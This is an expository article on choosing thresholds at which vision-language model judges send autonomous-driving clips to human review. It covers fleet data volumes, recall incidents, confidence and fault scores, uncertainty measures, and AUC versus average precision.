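# Automated video judges for autonomous driving: choosing the threshold that sends clips to human review

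## Video judges and the queue for human review

A video judge is a model that watches a short clip of recorded driving and returns a verdict or a score on how the car drove. It is usually a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images or video along with written instructions and replies in text. Companies that run self-driving cars have far more footage than their staff can watch, so a judge can score the clips first and send only those above a chosen threshold to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the time people spend watching ordinary driving, but lets more bad driving go unseen. This review happens after the drive, unlike the remote assistance in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), where a person answers a specific question from a robotaxi that is still on the road.

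### How much a fleet records

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported in February 2026 that its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is roughly 200,000 hours of driving. Watching all of it once, at normal speed and from a single camera, would take 5,000 people working 40 hours a week, or more than one and a half viewers for every car.

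The amount of footage to review is also growing. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In October, Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and aimed to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

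Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) write in *Asleep at the Wheel* that a single fleet vehicle can produce dozens of hours of video a week, most of it routine. This is consistent with the estimate above, which works out at about 67 hours per car. They use the term "clip triage" for ranking unlabelled clips so that the few worth a person's time come first. A clip here is a short stretch of driving video, usually between a few seconds and a minute long, that a judge or a reviewer treats as one item.

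### What a reviewer does with a clip

Reviewing clips involves diagnosing faults. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, describes the job in its advertisement for a *Triage Specialist*. The specialist first analyzes real-world runs, labels the root cause, adds comments, links the event to a ticket in the issue tracker, and works with "Detective Engineers" when the cause is unclear. Wayve also asks for accuracy "even over extended sessions", which suggests that the work is tiring.

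The label matters because it determines who repairs the fault. At Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's mobility technology subsidiary, staff used to review logged footage one event at a time, often frame by frame. Weights & Biases' *Driving toward zero traffic accidents* distinguishes a car that was "unable to detect" a green light from one that detected the light and then lost it. Someone has to look closely to tell which happened.

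### What goes missing if nobody looks

Two recalls from late 2025 show what companies can learn by reviewing how their vehicles drive. The manufacturers described both recalls in filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, for which no citation was issued, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists it as the first known case of a defect that affected 3,067 vehicles. In October engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and traced it to a software release that had gone out widely in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users, so the software sometimes calculated that the car was in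 the bus's way and should move. Waymo rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then the behaviour had led to 12 citations, the earliest on 25 September, and no collisions. The filing does not give the date on which anyone first examined the September recording, so it is weak evidence that monitoring found the problem before the police did. It is better evidence for tracking how often such events occur, because a single odd encounter with a bus could be a fluke, and it was the rising rate that prompted the analysis.

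Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, similarly found a pattern after a single event. On 26 August 2025, one of its cars made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its field data for similar crossings and had found 62 by 5 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Causes included double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. Zoox addressed the problems with two software updates, in November and December, across 332 vehicles. No crash had occurred, so crash reports alone would not have revealed any of the crossings.

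On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo declared its fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March. The Austin school district, which has its own means of recording violations, had by then documented 19. In one Austin case, from January 2026, the bus carried stop-arm cameras that photograph passing cars, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB. The Waymo car in that case had stopped and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on, and the agent answered "No". A school district or a regulator can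 therefore alert a company to a fault it has overlooked. But most faults happen out of range of anyone else's camera, and the company's own recording may be the only record of them.

Some events can be found without a video judge. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assigns a dedicated team to analyse, around the clock, every minimum-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, in which the car stops normal driving and brings itself to a safe state. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, preset criteria call for shutting the system down there. The car logs each of these manoeuvres, so the team can have a complete list. But the list omits cases where the car misjudges a situation and carries on smoothly, because its software registers no problem.

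### One clip, from recording to decision

For example, a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist on a narrow street, leaving half a metre of space, and drives on. The cyclist wobbles but does not fall. The robotaxi does not brake hard or call remote assistance. Its cameras record the whole day, and software later cuts the recording into clips, one of which shows the robotaxi passing the cyclist.

A clip is faulty if careful human review would find a driving fault in it, and sound otherwise. A clip can be faulty even if there is no collision. This definition makes human judgement the standard, although reviewers miss things and disagree with one another.

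*DriveJudge* (2026) prints the instructions for a simple video judge. A vision-language model is given the role of an expert driving instructor and shown frames from the video with the car's path over the next four seconds. It considers lane keeping, direction of travel, whether the car stays on the drivable area, safety around other road users, progress and comfort. It describes the scene and then gives a score from 0.0, for completely unreasonable or unsafe driving, to 1.0, for driving that follows all best practices. Suppose the model gives the cyclist clip 0.65. A team that wants a fault score, a number that rises with the likelihood of a fault, subtracts this from 1 to get 0.35. At this stage, the fault score should be higher for bad driving than for good, but there is no guarantee that 35 out of 100 clips with a score of 0.35 are faulty.

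A clip goes to human review if its score is at or above the threshold. If a faulty clip scores between 0.3 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 leaves it unwatched, which is a false negative, or missed fault. A threshold of 0.3 sends it to a person, along with every other clip that scores 0.3 or more, most of which may well be sound. The workload is the number of clips sent to people, or the hours they take to review.

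How bad this trade is depends on prevalence, the share of clips that are faulty. Suppose the cyclist clip belongs to a batch of 1,000, of which five are faulty, a prevalence of 0.5%. The threshold sends 50 clips to review, including four of the five faulty ones. The catch rate, or recall, is then 80%, and the review takes two and a half hours at three minutes per clip. Prevalence in the queue rises to 8%, or about one faulty clip in every 12. The cyclist clip is the one faulty clip among the 950 that nobody watches. Someone searching those clips in random order would watch about 475 on average before finding it.

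### Where a clip can go

A clip can be accepted without human review, sent to the ordinary review queue, or sent to a specialist. The Waymo paper *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (May 2023) gives the most detailed public account of how the human part can work. Waymo tunes the algorithms that pick out candidate events for very high recall, even though this produces many false alarms. Tiers of increasingly expert reviewers then check the candidates. In the paper's three-tier example, the first tier removes clear false alarms and passes everything else up, the second does the same with harder cases, and the third makes the final decision. A tier can consist of one reviewer or several who have to agree.

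In the cyclist's case, a first-tier reviewer might see at once that the car passed close by but not know whether it could have left more room. The clip then goes to a specialist, who can measure the gap from the sensor data and check for oncoming traffic. A team could also set a second, higher threshold to send some clips straight to a specialist, such as those that appear to show a collision.

Acceptance without a look differs from the other two because no later tier can correct a mistake, whereas a sound clip escalated by a first-tier reviewer can still be put right at the next tier. The Waymo paper describes estimating how many events the algorithms miss as "very challenging and time-consuming", because it means finding a few missed events in a very large amount of uneventful driving. For simplicity, it assumes that the algorithms miss nothing and that the human labels are perfect. Those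 assumptions are reasonable in a paper about statistics, but anyone choosing a threshold needs to know how many events are missed, and the first assumption sets that number to zero.

Another problem with borrowing Waymo's scheme is that it is designed to estimate how often each kind of event happens per mile, which requires reviewing only a random sample of the candidates. Its estimates are unbiased even when reviewers have seen only 10% of them. A team that wants to find and repair every fault has to review every candidate, because it will miss faults in any that are left out of the sample. The problem is worse for rare events. According to Waymo's paper, the event classes of most practical importance have fewer than five to ten events, and missing one or two of those barely changes an algorithm's overall accuracy figures.

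### What companies have disclosed

Waymo's current judge is the Critic. According to Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, it examines the "millions of road miles traveled each week", plus tens of billions in simulation, so that engineers can focus on the most complex cases. Waymo tunes it to catch violations of safety and traffic law, and smaller problems such as jerky turns or uncomfortable braking.

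Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes how the Critic is trained and used. Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions, which are too big to run over hundreds of millions of miles, and uses their output to train smaller "student" versions. The students go through the driving logs and flag problem scenarios. Waymo then generates better alternative behaviour from a flagged event, trains the driving software on it, tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it once it passes the company's safety process. Waymo does not say in the post at which points in this loop a person watches the clip. People evidently still do some of the work, because a recent Waymo job advertisement describes a team that triages driving and simulated events and watches for early warnings from the field. Waymo is seeking someone to automate more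 of that work as mileage grows.

The August post argues that without a good Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". A good Critic may not remove that risk entirely, because the earlier post says that the Critic and the driving software both derive from the same underlying model. If that model tends to misjudge the distance to a cyclist, the car may pass too close and the Critic may score the pass as fine. Waymo adapts the model separately for each role, which may reduce these shared errors, but neither post reports measuring them.

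Woven by Toyota's AutoTriage, by contrast, takes faults already logged during test drives and sorts them by cause, so that each reaches the right team. The public account of it is a customer story by Weights & Biases, written to promote the software that Woven used to track its experiments. It reports a tenfold increase in the "speed and scale" of triage with the same staff, but gives no count of clips and no error rate, so the result calls for some caution. Its account of the failures is more useful. For about a year the project made little headway, partly because the bug tickets held only low-resolution video while the human reviewers worked from high-quality logs. One early model struggled to tell a red light from a green one. Better footage, prompts written with triage experts, and a newer model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded) then improved the results. Even taken at face value, the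 tenfold gain is only in labelling known faults. An AutoTriage error may send a fault to the wrong team, whereas an error by a judge that screens raw footage can mean that no team ever learns of the fault.

Wayve is also moving toward automated triage. A second Wayve advertisement seeks an engineer to build triage bots and behavioural classifiers that reduce the work of its Triage Specialists, and to check how accurate the automated classifications are. The advertisement does not give their current accuracy.

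As of early December 2026, no operator appears to have published the threshold it uses or the share of faulty clips that falls below it. Waymo's posts on the Critic, the Woven story and the Wayve advertisements contain neither figure. The 2023 Waymo paper comes closest, but it only assumes that the share is zero. Outsiders can learn roughly how many miles a company's judge reviews in a week, but not how many close passes it misses.

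## What a judge's confidence measures

Some judges return a score that estimates how likely a clip is to be faulty, while others estimate how likely their own verdict is to be right. A team that confuses the two when setting a threshold will send the wrong clips to human review, even if the model is good.

### Fault score and verdict confidence

Suppose a judge estimates the probability p that a clip is faulty, and returns the verdict "faulty" if p is above 0.5 and "sound" otherwise. The fault score is p. The verdict confidence is the probability that the verdict is right, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. If p = 0.05, the verdict is "sound" with 95% confidence, which still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a fault. The clip may be worth three minutes of a reviewer's time if that fault could be a near miss with a cyclist.

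The table compares two rules for sending clips to human review. One sends a clip if the verdict confidence is below 80%, and the other sends it if the fault score is 0.05 or more.

| Fault score p | Verdict | Verdict confidence | Rule: confidence below 80% | Rule: fault score 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | sound | 99% | not sent | not sent |
| 0.05 | sound | 95% | not sent | sent |
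| 0.35 | sound | 65% | sent | sent |
| 0.60 | faulty | 60% | sent | sent |
| 0.97 | faulty | 97% | not sent | sent |

The confidence rule sends only clips with p between 0.2 and 0.8 to human review. It leaves out the clips most likely to be faulty, which someone has to watch to diagnose the fault. It also leaves out clips with p = 0.05, which can include many faulty ones if there are enough of them. If the scores are accurate, 400 such clips contain about 20 faulty ones, while 20 clips with p = 0.5 contain about ten. Under the confidence rule, reviewers would see only the second group and miss the 20 faulty clips in the first. Finding those 20 means watching all 400 clips, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with the effort of a review.

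Confident errors are harder to catch. If the judge misreads the gap to the cyclist and gives the faulty pass a p of 0.01, its verdict confidence is 99%, so the confidence rule doesn't send the clip to review. A fault-score threshold of 0.05 misses it too. The fault score is still the right quantity to threshold, but its accuracy depends on the judge's perception.

A team can easily convert a judge's confidence to a fault score if it has kept both the verdict and the confidence. For a "faulty" verdict, the fault score equals the confidence, and for a "sound" verdict, it equals one minus the confidence. The confidence alone is not enough, because 95% confidence could correspond to a fault score of 0.05 or 0.95.

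Most research on handing a model's doubtful answers to people uses verdict confidence. *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026), for example, starts from the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. This suits question answering, where one wrong answer is usually as bad as another. Because of this focus in the research, most of the figures below describe how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A score could do that well and still be poor at separating faulty clips from sound ones.

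*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi et al., 2026) describes a surveillance system that checks single video frames with yes/no questions, such as whether a frame shows a fight. A reply that is neither yes nor no counts as "Unclear" and raises no alert. For a driving judge, it would be safer to treat such a reply as a mid-range fault score, which would usually send the clip to human review.

Other scores are not probabilities. The 0.65 that the simple judge gave the cyclist clip could mean that the car certainly drove a little badly, or that it may have driven very badly. The more elaborate score that *DriveJudge* also proposes is not a probability either. It is a weighted average of rule checks for things like collisions and lane keeping, and a model chooses which rules apply to the scene.

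### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A vision-language model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To get a fault score, a team phrases the question so that the answer is a single token, say A for faulty and B for sound. It runs the judge once, reads the raw scores of A and B at the answer position, and applies softmax to those two scores alone. If B's raw score is higher by 3, the fault score is p = 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. *Video VLMs as Judges on Waymo's E2E Driving Set* (2026), a walkthrough that tests three small models on driving clips, uses the same method with ten letters for ten kinds of scene.

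Measuring confidence from token probabilities takes almost no computation beyond the run that produces the verdict. But the team needs access to those probabilities, which open-weight models provide and many commercial services do not.

The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives the model the question again with its own answer and asks it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. A program takes the first whole number in the reply and divides it by 100. This requires a short second run and works with any model, but 4% to 11% of replies contained no number, depending on the model and the benchmark. A team needs a rule for those clips, and the cautious one is to send them to a person.

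*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared token probability with stated confidence on the same predictions. The models chose among four names for the dish in each of 100 photographs, shown clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three levels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, token probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model was right on 93.5% of its 1,900 predictions, so these figures rest on roughly 120 mistakes, all about food.

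The stated confidence of the smallest uncompressed model, with 2 billion parameters, was on average closer to the model's true accuracy than its token probability was. But the stated confidence hardly varied, so it picked out the right answer only 56% of the time, compared with 95% for the token probability. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time looks well calibrated, but no threshold on its stated confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

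Compressing the same small model to 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. But the 95% figure fell to 80%, and the share of replies that stated a confidence fell from 99% to 64%. A team that compresses its judge to run it on more footage should therefore recheck the confidence scores as well as the verdicts.

Neither token probability nor stated confidence reliably shows when an image is too poor for the model to judge. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), a companion study of two small models, reports that severe darkening cut one model's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.22, while its token probability fell by 0.057 and its stated confidence by 0.029. The size of the accuracy drop is doubtful, because *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports an accuracy of 0.60 for the same model under the same darkening,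 with different prompts and more lenient marking. Even so, a judge for night driving probably needs a separate check on image quality.

There is less evidence from video, but it points the same way. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), mean confidence stayed at about 0.92 whether the model's six frames came from the whole clip or from only one half of it. Error rates barely differed, at 25% to 27%, so the missing half may not have mattered much for those questions. It would matter in a driving clip if the car passed a cyclist during that half. How well confidence matches accuracy also varies between models. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, and Qwen2.5-72B on finding the right moment in a video. Both did badly, but Gemini's answer probabilities were overconfident and Qwen's were not. A threshold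 chosen for one judge may therefore be useless for another.

### Running the judge several times

If token probabilities aren't available, a team can run the judge several times on the same clip, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and use the share of "faulty" verdicts as the fault score. If three runs out of ten return "faulty", the score is 0.3. *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration for the CVPR 2026 VidLLMs Challenge* (2026), an entry in a video question-answering contest, used a fixed number of runs because token probabilities were hard to obtain with Gemini's video input.

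Each vote requires a full run, and processing video takes a lot of computation. The *Video VLMs as Judges* walkthrough puts the computation for a single run with token probabilities at about one-sixteenth of that for sampling. A few votes are also too few to measure low fault scores well, and those scores matter most here. If each run has a 5% chance of returning "faulty", ten runs will all return "sound" about 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "faulty".

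The amount of randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature, also matters. At a temperature of 1, verdicts appear as often as their token probabilities predict, while lower temperatures make the leading answer more frequent. In the earlier example, where B's raw score was higher by 3, "faulty" would turn up about once in 21 runs at a temperature of 1 and about once in 22,000 at 0.3, the setting in the walkthrough.

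Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. *VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on questions about soccer clips and used a language model to decide which answers were wrong. Measures based only on how much the repeated answers varied were often close to chance at spotting the wrong ones. The best measure also compared these answers with the model's answers about copies of the clip with added noise and altered brightness, contrast and colour.

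### Rewording the question or altering the frames

Changing the input can reveal errors that repetition misses. The simplest change is to reword the question. Eight wordings require eight runs, and if the verdict changes between them, it depends more on the phrasing than on the driving. The wordings must mean the same thing, however. Cavasin and colleagues use three, which range from whether a frame shows a fight to whether an observer could reasonably conclude that it shows fighting-like behaviour or its consequences, and a model could correctly answer no to the first of these and yes to the second.

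Altering the video tests perception more directly, though the meaning of a stable verdict depends on the alteration. A good judge should return the same verdict if the frames shift by a fraction of a second, but its verdict on the pass should change if the cyclist is hidden. If it doesn't, the judge was probably not using the cyclist. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows that models can be wrong with high confidence when their answers depend little on the image. Among the fifth of answers that depended least on the image, 25% to 30% were both wrong and above the model's median confidence for most models on the HallusionBench benchmark. On the POPE benchmark, the share was 5% to 15%.

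Ren and Chandra combine several such checks. They run three models on four versions of each video: evenly spaced frames, slightly shifted frames, more frames, and frames in reverse order. A small statistical model learns from labelled examples which patterns of agreement go with right answers. Its score replaces the original confidence only if it clearly does better on a labelled sample of the new footage. Among the half of answers with the highest scores, the error rate fell by about 6.5 percentage points on both of their test sets, of 963 and 911 questions. The method needs 12 runs per question, plus the labels. An earlier version without labels from the new footage made the ranking worse in one setting, so a team cannot assume that the patterns of agreement that went with right answers elsewhere will do so on its own clips.

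### Asking several judges

*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) applies the idea of a second opinion to driving images. Three vision-language models each examine the same moment, aided by a separate detector's list of objects. A fourth model reads their reports and writes three candidate descriptions, and a fixed set of rules picks the one that best fits the detected objects. If the three models disagree about a hazard, the fourth leans toward reporting it if at least one gave a valid reason. This is sensible for review because a simple majority vote would drop a hazard that only one model reported.

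On 108 difficult, hand-checked frames, the combined system found 96.6% of the tags that applied, such as construction or bad weather, against 93.2% for the best single model, with about the same precision. The published recall figures all fit a total of 118 tags, which would mean the combined system found only four more. The 96.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by tag, where only bad weather, at 97%, exceeds 95%. The improvement in risk ratings is more convincing. The average distance from the human rating fell from 1.13 to 0.676 on a ten-point scale.

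The system takes about 60 seconds per frame on one consumer graphics card, roughly twice as long as the best single model. A 20-second clip sampled at one frame per second would take 20 minutes, far longer than a person needs to watch it. Because the system processes single frames, its judgments about motion, such as how quickly a car approached a cyclist, are only guesses.

Several judges can also make the same mistake. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested Qwen, Gemini, Claude and GPT models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, they scored only 0.07 to 0.25 at detecting acceleration and 0.08 to 0.33 at judging direction. If none of the judges can tell that a car is speeding up, their agreement that it drove smoothly is weak evidence that it did. Ren and Chandra also found cases where several model families confidently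 gave the same wrong answer because it matched common expectations, even though the video showed the opposite. For example, cars usually stop at red lights, so three judges might all report a stop when the car rolled through. Agreement is therefore a weaker reason to skip human review than disagreement is to request it.

### Entropy and disagreement

Researchers often summarise uncertainty as Shannon entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the possible answers:

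H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and the result is in bits. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0, when one answer is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely. With ten possible answers, it can reach 3.32. Clips with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 both have an entropy of 0.29 bits. Entropy therefore has the same defect as verdict confidence, because a rule that sends the highest-entropy clips to human review picks those with p near 0.5.

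It is more useful for finding out where the uncertainty comes from. If a judge gives N probability distributions for one clip, for example from N wordings of the question, the entropy of their average splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the single answers + disagreement between the answers

Disagreement is the total minus the average entropy. The *Video VLMs as Judges* walkthrough explains this with eight weather forecasters who estimate the chance of rain. The first two rows below come from the walkthrough, and the third is a mixture of the two.

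| Forecasts of rain | Average forecast | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight say 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Four say yes, four say no | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Four say 80%, four say 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Eight forecasters can average a 50% chance of rain in different ways, and the remedies differ. If all eight say 50%, adding a ninth of the same kind will not help. If four are certain of rain and four are certain of none, half of them are wrong, and it is worth finding out why. A video judge is split in the same way when its verdict depends on the wording of the prompt, which calls for a better prompt as well as human review of the clip.

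The two parts do not cleanly separate uncertainty in the scene from uncertainty in the model, although their textbook names, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, suggest that they do. A weak judge may return 50% for every wording of the question on a clip that any reviewer could settle at once. The split also depends on what the team varies. When the walkthrough reworded its question eight ways for 50 Waymo clips, average entropy was at least ten times as large as disagreement for all three judges, but different frames might have produced more disagreement.

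One-word answers from repeated runs cannot be used to separate average entropy from disagreement. Each answer is "faulty" or "sound" with no probability attached, so its entropy is zero. The average entropy is therefore also zero, and the whole total counts as disagreement. A judge whose probability of "faulty" is 0.5 in every run will return about four "faulty" and four "sound" verdicts in eight runs. Eight runs that were each certain, but split four to four, would produce the same record.

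### Does stated confidence depend on what the model saw?

A lack of training could explain why stated confidence performs poorly. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to state one confidence for what they saw in an image and another for their reasoning. It combines the two as 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower number. For example, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. Because there were no labels for whether the model had seen correctly, the method uses a substitute score. It hides 80% of the image and measures how much the token probabilities of the model's description change. A large change suggests that the description relied on the image. The score also rises when the description's tokens have low entropy.

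On 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and visual reasoning, the training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.421 to 0.098 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers then removed the images from one benchmark, which made its questions unanswerable. The original model's average confidence was still 0.698, while the trained model's fell from 0.834 with the images to 0.218 without them.

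This suggests that the trained model's confidence depends on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also depends on the model's written account of what it saw and how it reasoned. The paper first replaced parts of that account with different text. In the original 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the visual description left the confidence almost unchanged in about 40% of comparisons. After the *VL-Calibration* training, that share rose to 82–90%.

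The researchers also hid growing portions of the account from the model before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three-quarters of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. Across ten benchmarks, the original model was on average 0.043 more confident with its account than without it, while the trained one was 0.012 less confident. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the trained model's accounts, but confidence did not consistently drop after them.

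A judge's confidence doesn't have to change when one adequate description replaces another, so the first test is not conclusive. A stricter test compared correct descriptions with copies containing a single planted error. On average, the trained model's confidence was only 0.053 higher for the correct version, slightly less than the original model's difference of 0.059.

The two papers are compatible. In the second, the model could still see the image and the question when its account was hidden, so it could have based its confidence on how hard such questions usually are. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may learn to do something like this. A driving judge that did this might state 70% confidence for every night-time clip with a cyclist and be right about 70% of them, without lowering the number for the clip in which it misread the gap. Its confidence would help a team decide which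 kinds of clips to review, but not which clips within each kind. High confidence also may not reflect the doubts in the judge's written reasoning.

Both papers used still images and mostly small models, so a large video judge may behave differently. A team can run a similar test on its own judge by taking clips with known faults, cutting out the seconds that show the fault, and comparing the judge's fault scores before and after the cut. If a clip's score does not fall, it was not measuring the fault.

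## Whether the score separates faulty clips from sound ones

A threshold is useful only if faulty clips tend to score higher than sound ones. Otherwise, reviewers who watch the 50 highest-scoring clips will find no more faults than reviewers who pick 50 at random. A score's ranking power is how well it places faulty clips above sound ones. A team should measure this on labelled clips before choosing a threshold, because some judges with respectable published results rank no better than chance.

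### AUC and average precision

The most common measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty clip scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots the catch rate against the share of sound clips sent to review as the threshold moves. An AUC of 1 means that every faulty clip scores above every sound one. Random scores give 0.5, and a lower value means that faulty clips tend to score below sound ones.

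Average precision better reflects what a reviewer sees. If a reviewer worked down the list from the highest score and, at each faulty clip, noted the share of clips so far that were faulty, average precision would be the mean of those shares. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measuring image-analysis software, points out that random scores give an average precision about equal to the prevalence.

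In the batch of 1,000 clips, four of the five faulty ones reached the 50-clip review queue. In this hypothetical example, those four rank 5th, 12th, 20th and 45th, and the cyclist clip ranks 500th. The sound clip ranks higher in 567 of the 5 × 995 = 4,975 pairs of a faulty and a sound clip, so the AUC is 0.886. The faulty share of the clips ranked at or above each faulty clip is 1/5, 2/12, 3/20, 4/45 and 5/500, and the average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.123. By chance, the AUC would be 0.5 and the average precision about 0.005.

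An AUC of 0.886 can be misleading for a queue in which 46 of 50 clips are sound. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, trace this kind of error to misreading specificity, which here is the share of sound clips that the judge leaves out of review. In a queue with 1,000 sound clips and 5 faulty ones, a judge with 95% specificity would still send 50 sound clips to review, ten times the number of faulty clips. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with rare positives in which the AUC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32.

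Many researchers conclude that average precision is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer it. They show that the two measures differ mainly in which mistakes they penalise:

AUC = 1 − mean of F

average precision = 1 − (share of clips that are sound) × mean of F/S

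Both means are taken over the faulty clips. For each faulty clip, F is the share of sound clips that rank above it, and S is the share of all clips that rank at or above it. S is very small near the top of the list, so dividing by it gives mistakes there much more weight.

In the example, moving the cyclist clip from 500th to 50th place would raise the AUC from 0.886 to 0.976, but average precision only from 0.123 to 0.141. Moving the top faulty clip from fifth place to first would barely change the AUC but would more than double average precision, to 0.283. Yet only the first change would send another faulty clip to a reviewer. McDermott and colleagues argue that when a miss is worse than a false alarm, a measure should give more weight to corrections at low scores. Average precision gives more weight to corrections at high scores, and AUC weights all corrections equally. A team that chooses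 between judges on average precision alone may therefore pick one that orders the top of the queue better but makes worse misses.

Average precision is also hard to estimate from a few faulty clips. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarizes, is imprecise in small samples with few positives. Most of the studies below use such samples.

### Why accuracy misleads

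Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a judge when faults are rare. If five of 1,000 clips are faulty, a judge that calls every clip sound is 99.5% accurate but finds none of the faults. A judge that sends 50 clips to review and finds four of the five faults is only 95.3% accurate, because it flags 46 sound clips and misses one faulty clip.

*DriveJudge*, published by NVIDIA in June 2026, shows the same effect in real results. The researchers scored public recordings of human drivers with standard rules, such as those for lane keeping, collisions and progress, and kept stretches where the human scored badly. Annotators then decided whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The test set contains 1,083 two-second samples, about 252 of them (23.3%) faulty.

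The table gives accuracy at two thresholds on the driving-quality score, where a sample above the threshold counts as sound. The first row gives the calculated accuracy of a judge that calls every sample sound.

| Judge | Accuracy, cut at 0.7 | Accuracy, cut at 0.9 | AUC | Average precision on faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is sound | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.500 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 72.5% | 0.486 | 0.237 |
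| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 0.566 | 0.263 |
| Fixed driving rules | 66.9% | 44.0% | 0.577 | 0.263 |
| Simple classifier trained on image features | 77.0% | 33.5% | 0.584 | 0.333 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 80.9% | 84.0% | 0.789 | 0.590 |

GPT-5.4, since superseded, is more accurate than Gemini 3.1 or the fixed rules, but only as accurate as the judge that labels every sample sound. Its AUC is no better than chance. With this many samples, random scores would usually give an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54. Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. The simple classifier's accuracy falls from 77.0% to 33.5% when the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, although its ranking of the samples doesn't change.

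The scores from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge clearly help separate faulty samples from sound ones. Its average precision on faults is two and a half times the chance level, although its gain in accuracy looks modest, at seven percentage points over calling every sample sound.

Most of the score's ability to separate faulty clips from sound ones came from training on labelled driving. The researchers tested a 2-billion-parameter version with and without its main components. Without any training, the simple driving-instructor prompt gave an AUC of 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. Letting the model choose which rules a program should check raised this to 0.561. Training the simple judge on the labelled samples gave 0.687, and combining the training with the rules gave 0.780. The untrained result is discouraging for a team that plans to prompt an off-the-shelf model and threshold its answer,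 although a larger or newer model may do better.

The rules also limit how closely the judge can match the human labels. Even when the researchers used those labels to decide which rules applied, the score agreed with the labels on only 93.8% of samples.

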